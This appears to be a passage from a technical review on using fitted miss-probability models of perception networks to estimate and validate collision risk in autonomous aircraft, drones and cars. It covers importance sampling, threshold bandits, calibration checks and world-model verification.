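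They trained three networks with each method and ran the real detectors, not the fitted model, in 1,000 simulated encounters. Every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without avoidance. The detection rates come from the 1,000 validation images described earlier.

| Training method | NMACs compared with baseline | Intruders detected | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
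| Baseline | – | 38% | 78% |
| Changed loss | Slightly fewer | 37% | 82% |
| Chosen images | 33% fewer | 39% | 77% |
| Both | 37% fewer | 39% | 79% |

The number of NMACs fell by more than a third, though the detection rate hardly changed. The last column shows that the share of false reports did not rise, as it would have if the new networks had simply reported aircraft more readily.

The weights may not explain all of the improvement, however. Corso and colleagues drew the intruder's orientation at random for the baseline images, but for the chosen images they drew speeds and headings from the same nearly head-on ranges as in the test encounters. The new training set therefore resembled the test in ways unrelated to w(s). A third set, with the same headings but with h and τ drawn evenly, would separate the two effects.

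### Estimating the chance of a rare crash

The aircraft encounters ended in NMACs often enough to count them, but Innes and Ramamoorthy studied a system that almost never fails. In their CARLA simulation, a car follows another at 70 kilometres per hour, 15 metres behind. The front car brakes hard at the end of the road, and the following car brakes if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A run lasts 100 frames, or five seconds, and counts as a crash if the gap falls below 2 metres. The detector's hits and misses come from their network fitted to KITTI photographs, and everything else is deterministic.

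If the crash probability is μ, then N plain simulations estimate it with a relative error of about 1/√(Nμ). For a one-in-a-million crash, an error of 1% takes ten billion runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore used importance sampling, which simulates a worse detector on purpose and corrects for it afterwards. In each frame, the simulation draws a miss with an artificial probability m_q(s), called the proposal, instead of m(s). Each run then gets a weight W, the product of one factor per frame:

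- m(s)/m_q(s) for a miss;
- (1 − m(s))/(1 − m_q(s)) for a detection.

The estimate of μ is the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by the number of runs. It is unbiased if the proposal gives every possible crash some chance of occurring.

The two-look example shows why the correction works. Raising the miss probabilities from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.9 makes 72% of simulated encounters end in a collision instead of 8%. Each collision has the weight (0.4/0.8) × (0.2/0.9) = 0.111, so the estimate is 0.72 × 0.111 = 0.08, the correct value. If the detector always missed under the proposal, every run would end in a collision with a weight of exactly 0.08, and a single run would give the answer.

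No such shortcut exists over 100 frames, because the proposal also has to avoid pointless misses. A detector that fails while the front car is still far away adds nothing to the danger, but each of those misses multiplies the weight by a small factor. The proposal of Innes and Ramamoorthy is a small neural network whose input is the distance to the front car, so it can miss often at short range and behave normally elsewhere. They train it with an adaptation of the cross-entropy method:

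1. Set the proposal to imitate the fitted model, using 100 simulations.
2. Run 100 simulations with the current proposal and rank them by how close they came to a crash.
3. Keep the few worst and adjust the proposal to make runs like them more likely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, tightening the standard until only crashes count.
5. Run 100 more simulations and calculate the estimate from these.

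In step 3, runs that the real detector would be more likely to produce get more weight, but the raw weights vary so widely that one run could determine the whole adjustment. Innes and Ramamoorthy raise each weight to the power 0.1, so that a ratio of 10²⁰ between two weights becomes a ratio of 100. This smoothing does not bias the final estimate, which uses the true weights.

| How the simulation draws misses | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
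|---|---|---|---|
| From the fitted model | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% in every frame | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% in every frame | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| From the learned proposal | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The flat 50% proposal produces the most crashes and the worst estimates. A typical crash from it is about 10⁶⁹ times less likely under the fitted model than a typical crash from the learned proposal. The estimate depends on a few runs with unusually large weights, and 1,000 runs contain too few of them. The learned proposal detects the front car 98% to 99.9% of the time at safe distances, like the fitted model, and lowers that rate only as the gap becomes dangerous. It needs about 1,100 training runs and 100 final runs, far fewer than the 2 × 10¹⁴ plain simulations needed to expect one crash.

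The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ over ten repetitions. When Innes and Ramamoorthy ranked the runs by two other measures of closeness to a crash, they obtained 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody can check any of these estimates by plain simulation.

The figure also rests on two assumptions about m(s): that frames are independent given the state, and that the fitted model is well calibrated. Innes and Ramamoorthy call calibration their core assumption. Seven independent misses at 1% each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴. If the true miss rate were 2%, seven misses would be 128 times as likely. If the miss rate were 1% but gaps in detection averaged ten frames, as in the Markov chain of the previous section, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.9⁶, or about one in 190. Sampling error therefore matters less here than either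 assumption. Importance sampling doesn't require independence, so an analyst with a model of persistent misses could use the same algorithm and make the probability of each miss depend on the previous frame as well as the state.

### Testing learned proposals where the answer is known

For less extreme risks, plain simulation can provide a reference value for checking other estimators. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports ten million plain simulations of each of four systems, which gave failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. The paper then compares several estimators using 50,000 simulations each, in which plain sampling should produce only one to three failures. Plain sampling was off by 28% to 81% on average, and the paper's new state-dependent method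 by 6% to 18%. Averaged over ten repetitions, the new method's estimates were within 6% of the reference values, so it had little bias.

A simpler proposal that ignored the state missed half the failures in one of the systems, a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. The proposal learned to push the pendulum only one way, so its estimate was about half the true value. The repetitions agreed closely with each other, so their spread did not reveal the error. Any crash estimate from importance sampling can be too low for this reason.

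These results support learned, state-dependent proposals in general, but they do not extend to probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁵, and none of the four systems included missed detections. In the aircraft system, for example, perception was assumed to be perfect and the intruder's vertical rate varied. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses a related gap with an estimator that has a finite-sample guarantee.

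Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) have since applied learned sampling to commercial software in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested the planner of a self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in ahead of it. They added errors to the position that the truck perceived, and these errors grew with distance. The truck never crashed in 2,000 plain simulations, but the crash probability could still have been as high as about 0.15%. After 1,000 training runs each, a method that searches for likely crashes produced crashes in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a method designed to find varied crashes produced them in 3.1%.

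Neither result is a crash probability, because Warner and colleagues did not reweight the runs. They chose an error distribution as a requirement rather than measuring the truck's sensors, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

### Working back to a requirement

A manufacturer that has not yet built its detector needs the calculation in reverse: how good must detection be to keep the collision risk acceptable? Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, answer this for the same kind of aircraft. They replace m(s) with something much cruder, a straight line that gives the detection probability at range r:

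d(r) = y₀(1 − r/x₀) for r between 200 and 1,000 metres, and 0 elsewhere.

Here y₀ is the line's value at zero range, and x₀ is the range at which the line reaches zero. With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000 metres, the camera detects an aircraft 500 metres away with probability 0.75. The horizontal field of view is a third parameter.

To describe an existing network, Katz and colleagues measured its detection rate at each range and chose a line that stays at or below the measurements. They did this for the baseline and for a risk-driven network from the 2022 study. In a check with 200 encounters, using the lines resulted in more NMACs than using the real networks. The cut-offs are also pessimistic. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, ignoring everything beyond 1,000 metres discards all detections made more than ten seconds before the aircraft meet. Ignoring everything within 200 metres loses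 little, because two seconds is too late to manoeuvre.

The risk depends strongly on the slope of the line. Suppose the detector gets three looks at a hazard, at 900, 800 and 700 metres, and one detection is enough. With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000, the chance of missing the hazard on all three looks is 0.45 × 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.06. With x₀ = 1,000, it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50.

Katz and colleagues accept a combination of parameters if the probability of an NMAC is below 0.3. All of their encounters would end in an NMAC without avoidance, so this probability is also the risk ratio, the number of NMACs with the system divided by the number without it. The probability of an actual collision is much lower. In a 2025 review of collision avoidance systems, Katz and colleagues put the probability that an NMAC is a collision below 0.1. That estimate applies to the usual NMAC limits of 100 feet vertically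 and 500 feet horizontally (about 30 and 152 metres), which differ from the 50 and 100 metres used here.

### Finding the safe combinations cheaply

The direct search tries 21 values of x₀ from 1,000 to 3,000 metres, 21 values of y₀ from 0.8 to 1.2, and eight fields of view from 30° to 100°. With 10,000 encounters for each of the 3,528 combinations, it takes about 35 million simulations. Katz and colleagues ran them all to get a correct answer to compare faster methods against.

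Most of that effort is wasted on combinations that are obviously safe or obviously unsafe. A "threshold bandit" directs simulations to where they are most useful by choosing which combination to try next after every encounter. It treats each combination like a slot machine with an unknown failure rate. It favours combinations that are probably safe or have had few trials, and it stops testing a combination once the probability that its failure rate is below 0.3 exceeds 95%.

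The basic version learns about each combination separately. But a detector with x₀ = 2,000 must be nearly as safe as one with x₀ = 2,100, so Katz and colleagues use a method they call smoothing bandits, which adds a fraction of the neighbouring combinations' successes and failures to each combination's own. The fraction shrinks with distance.

Suppose one combination has had 10 encounters with one NMAC. If all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that its failure rate is below 0.3 is 89%, which is too low for acceptance. A neighbouring combination has had 20 encounters with two NMACs, and its results count half, which adds 10 encounters and one NMAC. The probability rises to 97%, and the method accepts the first combination without new simulations.

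Sharing results between neighbouring combinations is risky where the failure rate changes quickly, because results from a safe combination could make an unsafe neighbour appear safer than it is. The method therefore learns from the data how far to share around each combination, and shares less where neighbours' results differ.

Katz and colleagues first tried the method on a pendulum whose full search took 4.4 million simulations. Smoothing bandits found most of the safe combinations after 500 simulations, while the basic bandit and a Gaussian process had found most of them after 5,000. After 2,000 simulations, the smoothing bandit had wrongly accepted two combinations, which is within the error rate that a 95% standard allows. On the aircraft problem, the version that learns how far to share was again the most efficient, and at least 95% of the combinations it accepted were safe. The Gaussian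 process needs a fixed number of simulations at each point. With 100, it could not classify borderline cases and rejected many safe combinations, and with 5,000 it was slow.

### A requirement per image

When the controller uses a simple voting rule, algebra can replace the simulations. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a camera that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it appears in at least six, so it fails when the detector misses seven or more. If misses are independent with probability p, the chance of failure is

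Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, with k running from 7 to 12.

The failure probability reaches the assessment's limit at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, where the failure probability is about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of that limit.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and concludes that the formula can set a requirement but cannot verify that a detector meets the safety target. If one sign in 1,000 went undetected in every image, like the unusual cars in the previous section, the miss rate per image would barely change, but the detector would fail in at least 10 of every 10,000 operations, five times the target.

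### Choosing between manoeuvres

A company that already has a detector can use its detection rates to design the rest of the system. Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, did this at Amazon Prime Air for a drone that must avoid helicopters, small aeroplanes, ultralights and balloons. Ten times a second, their simulation, which renders no images, reports the intruder with a probability equal to the real system's detection rate at that distance, and adds a realistic error to the reported position. The drone's actual tracking software then processes these reports.

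They compared two rules for choosing an escape direction. The first steers the drone directly away from the point where the intruder is expected to pass. The second accounts for the camera measuring direction well but distance badly. Most of the position error lies in the plane defined by the drone's and intruder's paths, so the second rule has the drone leave that plane by the shortest route.

| 10,000 simulated encounters | Collisions | Risk ratio |
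|---|---|---|
| No manoeuvre | 980 | 100% |
| Away from the predicted point | 81 | 8.3% |
| Away from the plane | 34 | 3.5% |

Here a collision means that an aircraft enters a cylinder 7 metres in radius and 7 metres high around the drone (or, for a balloon, a sphere 17.5 metres in radius). The overall risk ratios make both rules look more effective than they are against other traffic, because balloons account for 566 of the 980 collisions without a manoeuvre and each rule avoided all but one of those. Without the balloons, the ratios are 19% and 8%. Callari and colleagues therefore report each aircraft type separately and recommend using the separate figures for airspace with different traffic.

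Nine of the 34 remaining collisions, and 48 of the 81, happened only because the drone manoeuvred. More detections therefore do not always reduce risk. A line drawn below the measured detection rates, like the one in the 2023 requirements study, is conservative only if manoeuvres rarely cause collisions.

The detection rate in this simulation depends on distance. For road traffic, *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* found that simulating misses based on distance alone produces implausible patterns, such as a car missing the vehicle next to it but detecting a hidden one farther away. This is less of a problem in the open sky, where aircraft seldom hide one another.

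### How errors in m(s) affect each use

Suppose that every true miss probability is 25% higher than the fitted one. In the two-look example, the miss probabilities become 0.5 and 0.25, and the total risk rises from 0.08 to 0.125. The weight w rises only from 0.2 to 0.25 at the first look and stays at 1 at the second. A state's weight depends only on the miss probabilities of later states, and multiplying all the weights by the same factor would not change the training images. An error in how miss probability varies between states can distort the training. For example, a model that underestimates the miss probability at short range gives too little weight to early detections. Even then, the training set is only less useful. Corso and colleagues tested their new detectors with real image processing in the loop, so a bad m(s) could not have made an unsafe detector look safe.

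For a rare crash, the same 25% compounds with every miss, multiplying the crash probability by 4.8 over seven misses and by 87 over 20. The car in the CARLA study brakes only for obstacles within 10 metres, so the fitted miss probability beyond that distance has no effect on the crash rate. An average score over all the KITTI obstacles, near and far, is therefore a weak check on the part of the model that determines the crash rate. New data would be more useful if they showed obstacles at short range, preferably in sequences.

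A requirement is either met or not, so an error in the estimated miss probabilities matters only if it moves the risk across the threshold. In the three-look example with x₀ = 2,000 metres, raising each miss probability by 25% doubles the chance of missing all three, from 0.06 to 0.12, but the detector still meets the threshold of 0.3. If the risk were close to the threshold, a much smaller error would change the result. Underestimating misses would then mean approving an unsafe detector, which is worse than rejecting a good one, so the upper limits computed earlier for model checking are more suitable here than a best estimate.

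Comparisons such as Amazon's are less sensitive to errors in the detection rate, because they test both rules on the same encounters with the same random draws. A detection rate that is somewhat too high would lower both risk ratios and probably leave their order unchanged. The order did change when Callari and colleagues halved the vertical room for manoeuvre from 30 metres to 15. The rule that steers away from the plane then became the worse of the two, with a risk ratio of 12.7% against 8.8%, because most of its escapes were vertical.

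## Testing whether the model can stand in for the detector

The risk calculations are valid only if the fitted model behaves like the camera and detector it replaces. An analyst can test this at three levels:

| What has to match | What the analyst compares | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Miss probability in each state | Predicted probabilities with hits and misses | Separate images that the fit did not use |
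| Sequence of hits and misses | Number and length of gaps in detection | Labelled video or rendered sequences |
| Accident rate | Closed-loop runs with the detector and with the model | Full simulation with images |

A model can have the right probability in every state and still predict the wrong accident rate. Suppose a car gets three looks at an obstacle and crashes only if it misses all three. In 90% of approaches the detector finds the obstacle every time, and in the other 10% the obstacle has an unusual colour and the detector misses it every time. The miss probability is 0.1 at each look, so a model that returns 0.1 is right. But if the simulation draws each look independently, it predicts a crash in 0.1³ of approaches, or one in 1,000, when the real rate is one in ten.

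A model can also predict the right accident rate from the wrong miss probabilities. In the earlier example with two looks at an intruder, the miss probabilities were 0.4 and 0.2 and the risk was 0.08. A model that swapped the two probabilities would give the same risk and pass a closed-loop test. But if a new controller could act only on the first look, the real risk would be 0.4 and the model would predict 0.2.

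Frame-by-frame agreement is too strict a test because the model's inputs do not determine the detector's output, as *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* points out. If the miss probability m is 0.2, even a perfect model that samples its misses independently of the detector's agrees with the detector in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of frames.

To test sequences of detections, the analyst can run the model many times along the recorded states and count the detection gaps long enough to cause an accident. If the recordings contain 12 such gaps, while the model produces three on average and almost never more than eight, its misses are not clustered enough.

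### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows whether predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. The analyst sorts held-out trials into groups by predicted miss probability, then plots each group's observed miss rate against its average prediction. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Here is an invented example with 2,000 trials:

| Predicted miss probability | Trials | Average prediction | Observed miss rate | Gap / standard error |
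|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.045 | +0.8 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.57 | +2.4 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.89 | −0.6 |

Only the group between 0.3 and 0.7 is clearly off the diagonal. The model underestimates misses there by about seven percentage points.

A good diagram is fairly weak evidence, because even a useless model can produce one. The baseline aircraft detector missed 62% of the intruders in its validation images, so a model that returned 0.62 for every state would produce a single point exactly on the diagonal.

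The diagram can also hide errors that cancel. In the earlier symmetry example, the miss probability was 0.2 for intruders above and 0.4 for intruders below, and the pooled model returned 0.3 for both. Among trials with a prediction of 0.3, 30% are misses, so the diagram looks perfect although the model is wrong on both sides. To find such errors, the analyst also has to group the trials by state, for example by bands of h and τ, and compare predicted and observed misses in each group.

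### Proper scores

A score is proper if predicting the true probability gives the best average result. Cross-entropy is proper, as shown earlier, and so is the Brier score, the average of (m̂(s) − ε)². Unlike a reliability diagram, a proper score also reflects how well a model separates easy states from hard ones.

The two scores penalise errors very differently when misses are rare. Predicting q when the true miss probability is m adds (q − m)² to the expected Brier score. It adds

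m log(m/q) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − q))

to the expected cross-entropy. The last column below shows the effect on the probability of three independent misses.

| True m | Predicted | Added Brier score | Added cross-entropy | Three misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 1.7 times too likely |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | A million times too unlikely |

The Brier score penalizes the harmless error a hundred times as much as the dangerous one. Cross-entropy is therefore better for rare misses, although it still averages over all the test states.

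Innes and Ramamoorthy assume that their driving model is well calibrated, but the two measures they report, cross-entropy and ROC-AUC, do not test calibration directly. They say the assumption could fail if the simulated situations are far from anything in the training photographs, or if the inputs leave out something relevant to safety.

### The few states that decide accidents

Suppose 100 of 10,000 held-out trials fall in the states where a miss can still cause an accident. The model predicts a miss probability of 0.02 in those states, where the true probability is 0.2, and is perfect everywhere else. Each of the 100 trials adds about 0.30 to the expected cross-entropy, which raises the average over all 10,000 by only 0.003. In the driving study, the ordinary neural network and the Bayesian one differed by four times as much. But if a crash requires two independent misses in these states,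 the model underestimates the probability of a crash by a factor of 100.

The analyst would see the error by looking at the same 100 trials separately, since they would contain about 20 misses where the model predicts two. Sadeghi and colleagues used a simple version of this idea when they scored their LiDAR substitute only on objects within 50 metres, because anything farther away was unlikely to affect the car. For their larger experiment, they also balanced the training batches over distance so that the many distant vehicles would not dominate the training.

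A more exact method uses the weight w(s), the extra risk from a miss in state s. The earlier formula for the effect of a small change in m(s) also gives the effect of a small error, and the analyst can estimate the total over all states from held-out trials. If r(s) is the probability of reaching state s in an encounter and q(s) is the probability of drawing it as a test state, then

error in risk ≈ (1/n) Σ [r(s) w(s)/q(s)] (ε − m̂(s)),

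where the sum runs over n test trials. A positive result means that the model understates the risk. In the two-look example, suppose the true miss probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25 instead of 0.4 and 0.2. With unlimited trials, the formula gives 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.04. The risk actually rises by 0.045.

The estimate is most precise when most of the test states have a large r(s)w(s). Corso and colleagues used w(s) to choose training images, and it could also be used to choose test images. However, both r(s) and w(s) depend on the fitted model, so if the fit is bad, the test could miss the states where the model is wrong. The analyst should therefore draw some of the test states uniformly.

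None of this corrects for misses that persist between frames. The formula assumes independence given the state, as the risk calculation does.

### The detector and its substitute in the same simulation

The most direct test is to run the closed loop twice, once with the real detector and once with the model. Sadeghi and colleagues did this first in a scenario designed to depend on missed detections. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car follows a fast vehicle that suddenly changes lane and reveals a parked car ahead. They compared the real LiDAR detector with a small neural network, a logistic regression, a model that only added errors to positions and speeds, and perfect knowledge of the scene.

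| Source of the car's information | Hardest braking (share of maximum) | Time of hardest braking | Average distance from the real detector's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 100% | 13.5 s | – |
| Neural network | 100% | 13.5 s | 8% |
| Logistic regression | 52% | 15.8 s | 32% |
| Position and speed errors only | 38% | 19.0 s | 98% |
| Perfect knowledge | 9% | 19.9 s | 100% |

The last column gives distances relative to the perfect-knowledge case. The model without misses produced almost the same path as that case, even though its position errors were realistic on average. In this scenario, missed detections matter far more than small errors in position.

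The logistic regression shows that an overall detection rate can be misleading. On the test scenes it detected 24% of objects, against 48% for the real detector and 53% for the neural network. (The paper's table is inconsistent with its text, according to which the regression missed a similar proportion to the detector.) Although it missed far more objects than the real detector, it made the car brake only half as hard, which suggests that it missed objects in different situations. The focal loss that Sadeghi and colleagues used to train it may be partly responsible, because it distorts probabilities.

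Their larger experiment covered varied town and motorway driving, with the 60 and 63 vehicle collisions mentioned earlier. The match is less precise than it looks. If the collisions are independent events, the 95% range for the ratio of the two rates is

(63/60) × exp(±1.96 √(1/60 + 1/63)),

or 0.74 to 1.50. The substitute could therefore have produced a quarter fewer collisions than the detector in the long run, or half as many again. The car also completed 94% of its routes with the substitute and 82% with the detector, so collisions per completed distance were about 8% lower with the substitute, if the routes were similar in length.

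The median time between collisions was also shorter with the detector. If both sets of drives lasted about equally long, the detector's collisions must have been more tightly clustered, possibly because the substitute treats each object in each frame separately, while real misses persist across frames.

In the 200-encounter check by Katz and colleagues, the deliberately cautious straight-line model produced more NMACs than the real aircraft detectors. It also ranked the baseline and risk-driven networks in the same order of safety as the real detectors did. Both results support using the model to set requirements, but they don't show that its collision rates are accurate. The paper gives no NMAC counts for this check, so readers cannot tell how conservative the model is. With only two networks to compare, a random ranking would be right half the time.

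### How many runs a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two accident rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst needs about

n = 7.8 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d²

runs with each system. Telling 30% from 40% takes about 350 runs each, and telling 30% from 33% takes about 3,700. With 200 runs each, only a difference of about 13 percentage points or more is likely to show up.

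Running both systems on the same encounters can help, because much of the variation comes from the encounters. Suppose the outcomes differ in 30 of 200 encounters, with an NMAC only under the model in 22 and only under the detector in eight. The paired statistic from the symmetry tests gives z = (22 − 8)/√30 = 2.6, which is fairly clear evidence of a difference. If the overall rates were near 30%, an unpaired comparison of the same totals would give a z of only about 1.5.

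A test that finds no difference does not prove that the two systems are equivalent. The analyst should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. At rates near 30%, an unpaired comparison with 200 runs of each system has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Directly comparing accident rates with the model and with the real detector is impractical when accidents are rare. Estimating the ratio of the two rates to within 10% requires about 850 accidents with each system. If one encounter in a million ends in an accident, that means running the detector on rendered images from about 850 million encounters. Cleaveland and colleagues could compare their model with a real detector using only 500 runs because the car crashed in most of them.

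For rarer accidents, the analyst can use importance sampling with the fitted model to simulate many crashes, then render images of the sequences leading up to them and run the real detector on those images. This shows whether the detector misses as often, and for as long, as the model predicts. It tests the model where its errors matter most, but it cannot reveal a type of crash that the model never produces.

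### When the detector changes

A fitted m(s) describes one set of network weights at one confidence threshold, and retraining changes the weights. Corso and colleagues fitted their model to a baseline detector and used that model to help train a replacement, which led to 37% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) at almost the same detection rate. Most of the improvement probably came, therefore, from detecting intruders at more useful times.

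If the old model reproduced the baseline's NMAC rate exactly, using it for the new detector would overstate the rate by 1/0.63 − 1, or about 59%, which is a conservative error. But a different retraining could shift detections away from the critical states. The old model would then understate the risk, and the problem would not show up in the overall detection rate.

Corso and colleagues allow for this mismatch by using conditional value at risk, which gives more weight to bad outcomes, but only to those that have some probability under the old model. It cannot help if the old model gives a miss probability of zero in a state where the new detector misses 20% of the time. They say that systems designed this way need further safety validation before deployment.

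Refitting takes little work if the analyst has kept the original images. The new detector can process the same 10,000 images without any new rendering, as long as it wasn't trained on any of them.

### Real photographs in an unrealistic simulator

The argument that simulation does not need photorealistic images applies when the model is fitted to real images first and then replaces the detector in simulation. Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted their model to a detector's results on real photographs. Their simulator then supplied only the model's inputs, such as distance and vehicle type. No rendered image reached a detector, so an artificial-looking road has no effect on the result if the model's errors match the real detector's in every state.

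The model's errors have to match the detector's in every situation that arises in the simulation, but we can check this only for situations in the photographs. If all the photographs come from dry days, when the detector misses 2% of vehicles, but 10% of journeys are in rain, when it misses 30%, the model gives a miss rate of 0.02 instead of the true average of 0.048. Even if frames are independent within a journey, the probability of five straight misses is about 0.1 × 0.3⁵ = 0.00024, while the model gives 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion.

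Cross-validation would not reveal the problem, because the held-out photographs are also from dry days. Innes and Ramamoorthy expected their Bayesian network to do better than the ordinary one, and suggest that its advantage may not have appeared because the test photographs were too similar to the training photographs. They propose testing such models on unfamiliar images.

The trials behind the 2022 aircraft model came from a flight simulator, so they do not show that the model is accurate for real cameras. To check that, an analyst would have to collect real images with known h and τ and compare the observed misses with the predictions. If the model predicts 20 misses in 100 independent encounters and the detector misses 31, the gap is 2.75 standard errors, and the simulator images were probably too easy. The test is most useful at ranges where a detection still leaves time to manoeuvre,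 and in the weather and backgrounds the aircraft will meet in service.

### Taking a model to a new environment

If the mix of conditions changes but the trials recorded those conditions, the analyst can recalculate the average with the new mix. Otherwise, the analyst needs new trials to test whether the old model still fits. Peper and colleagues, whose method was introduced in the discussion of bounds, use the new data to calculate the chance that the new environment's probabilities lie inside the old intervals. They then combine this confidence that the model fits with a minimum probability that the system is safe if it does.

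A test in August 2025 used an artificial system that moves across a 12-by-12 area towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The model had 576 square cells, with 200 position estimates in each. The system was then run 1,000 times in each of several environments, some unchanged and some with a constant error added to the position estimates.

| Environment | Number tested | Successful runs | Median confidence that the model fits |
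|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Added error of 2.45 to 3 | 10 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0 |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. With an added error of 2.45, half the runs failed, so counting failures would have revealed the change. Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors, where such a check would be most useful, because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model. They also tested a simulated car that uses a camera, but its new data had the same level of image noise as the old.

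A median confidence of 0.7 means half the cells have a confidence of at least 0.7, and the other half could have any lower value. The safety guarantee requires the probabilities in all 576 cells to lie inside their intervals at once. If the cells were independent and each had a confidence of 0.7, the chance of this would be 0.7⁵⁷⁶, or about 10⁻⁸⁹. Peper and colleagues suggest focusing future checks on the states that matter most in the safety calculation.

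A new environment fits wider intervals more easily, but wider intervals also weaken the guarantee. For example, every environment fits an interval from 0 to 1, so we can prove almost nothing from it.

For a yes-or-no detector, the number of new trials is manageable. Take a bin whose old interval for the miss probability runs from 0 to 0.024, and treat all values as equally likely before the new trials. After n trials without a miss, the chance that the true value lies in the interval is

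1 − 0.976ⁿ⁺¹.

The analyst reaches 95% confidence in a single bin after 123 trials without a miss. Reaching 95% confidence in 40 such bins together takes about 275 trials without a miss in each, or 11,000 in all. A few misses would raise that number. The analyst could also use the same trials to refit m(s) in the new environment.

### Generating the image instead of the miss

A world model replaces only the camera. It is a neural network that generates an image from the state, which the real perception network then processes. Verification software can follow whole ranges of states through both networks and prove that no starting state in a range leads to an accident.

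Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, built a world model that produces exactly one image for each state. They tested it on four simulated tasks, including a braking car, and found that accurate images did not guarantee accurate behaviour. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, they compared a version trained only to reproduce images with the final version, which they also trained so that its images led the controller to give the same commands as real images. The image-only version had a slightly lower image error, 0.0023 against 0.0029, but its average error in the controller's commands was 0.248, against 0.018 for the final version. Its path deviated from the true one by 3.05% of the state range, against 0.07% for the final version.

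The final version's deviations over 20 starting states averaged 0.07% to 0.80% on three tasks and 4.45% on the braking car. The "real" images in these comparisons came from simulators. The verification took 400 to 800 seconds on an ordinary processor and settled between 92% and 99% of the starting states for three tasks, but only 44% for the braking car.

With one image per state, a deterministic detector either always misses in that state or never does. If changing backgrounds make the true miss probability 0.25, the model may show a typical image in which the detector succeeds, and the analysis will then treat a miss as impossible.

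In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) added inputs for physical conditions such as lighting to their model. Each condition can vary over a range, so each state corresponds to a set of images. On held-out simulator frames, their colour model was more accurate than an earlier image generator with about 130 times as many parameters.

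The test case for the verification was an emergency-braking car. Its starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, were divided into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as safe only if every starting state in it is safe for every image the generator can produce.

| Image generator and method | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier greyscale generator, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
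| Earlier greyscale generator, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour world model, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all of the unresolved colour cells had yet to be analysed with the new method, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). The 2022 aircraft risk calculation took under ten seconds on one desktop processor, once the 10,000 images were ready. The systems differ too much for an exact comparison of computing time.

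The world-model analysis lets conditions change or stay the same from frame to frame in any way, so it covers persistent misses without assuming that frames are independent. But it does not use the probability of each condition. If the perception network fails in one kind of light, the analysis marks the cell unsafe whether that light occurs every day or once in a century. A fitted miss probability makes it possible to distinguish those two cases and to estimate how much a better detector would reduce the accident rate.

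World models have an advantage when the detector changes, because the detector remains part of the analysis. Akinwande and colleagues collect their training images while the controller steers using the true state, and they fit the generator to the images alone. If they retrain only the perception network, they can probably keep the generator and just repeat the verification. Geng and colleagues include the controller's commands in training, so their world model may need retraining too.

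Both studies state that their guarantees hold only for the system with generated images, and neither proves how closely that system matches one with a real camera. Verification is also limited by the size of the perception network. In about ten GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with a simple network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with a more accurate one of 1.73 million, which is still much smaller than the aircraft detector's 7.2 million.

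Their braking images are also only 32 by 32 pixels. The ViSafe drone camera described earlier needs an aircraft to span about 14 pixels for reliable tracking. If its picture were shrunk to 32 pixels high, an aircraft that size would span about a fifth of a pixel.
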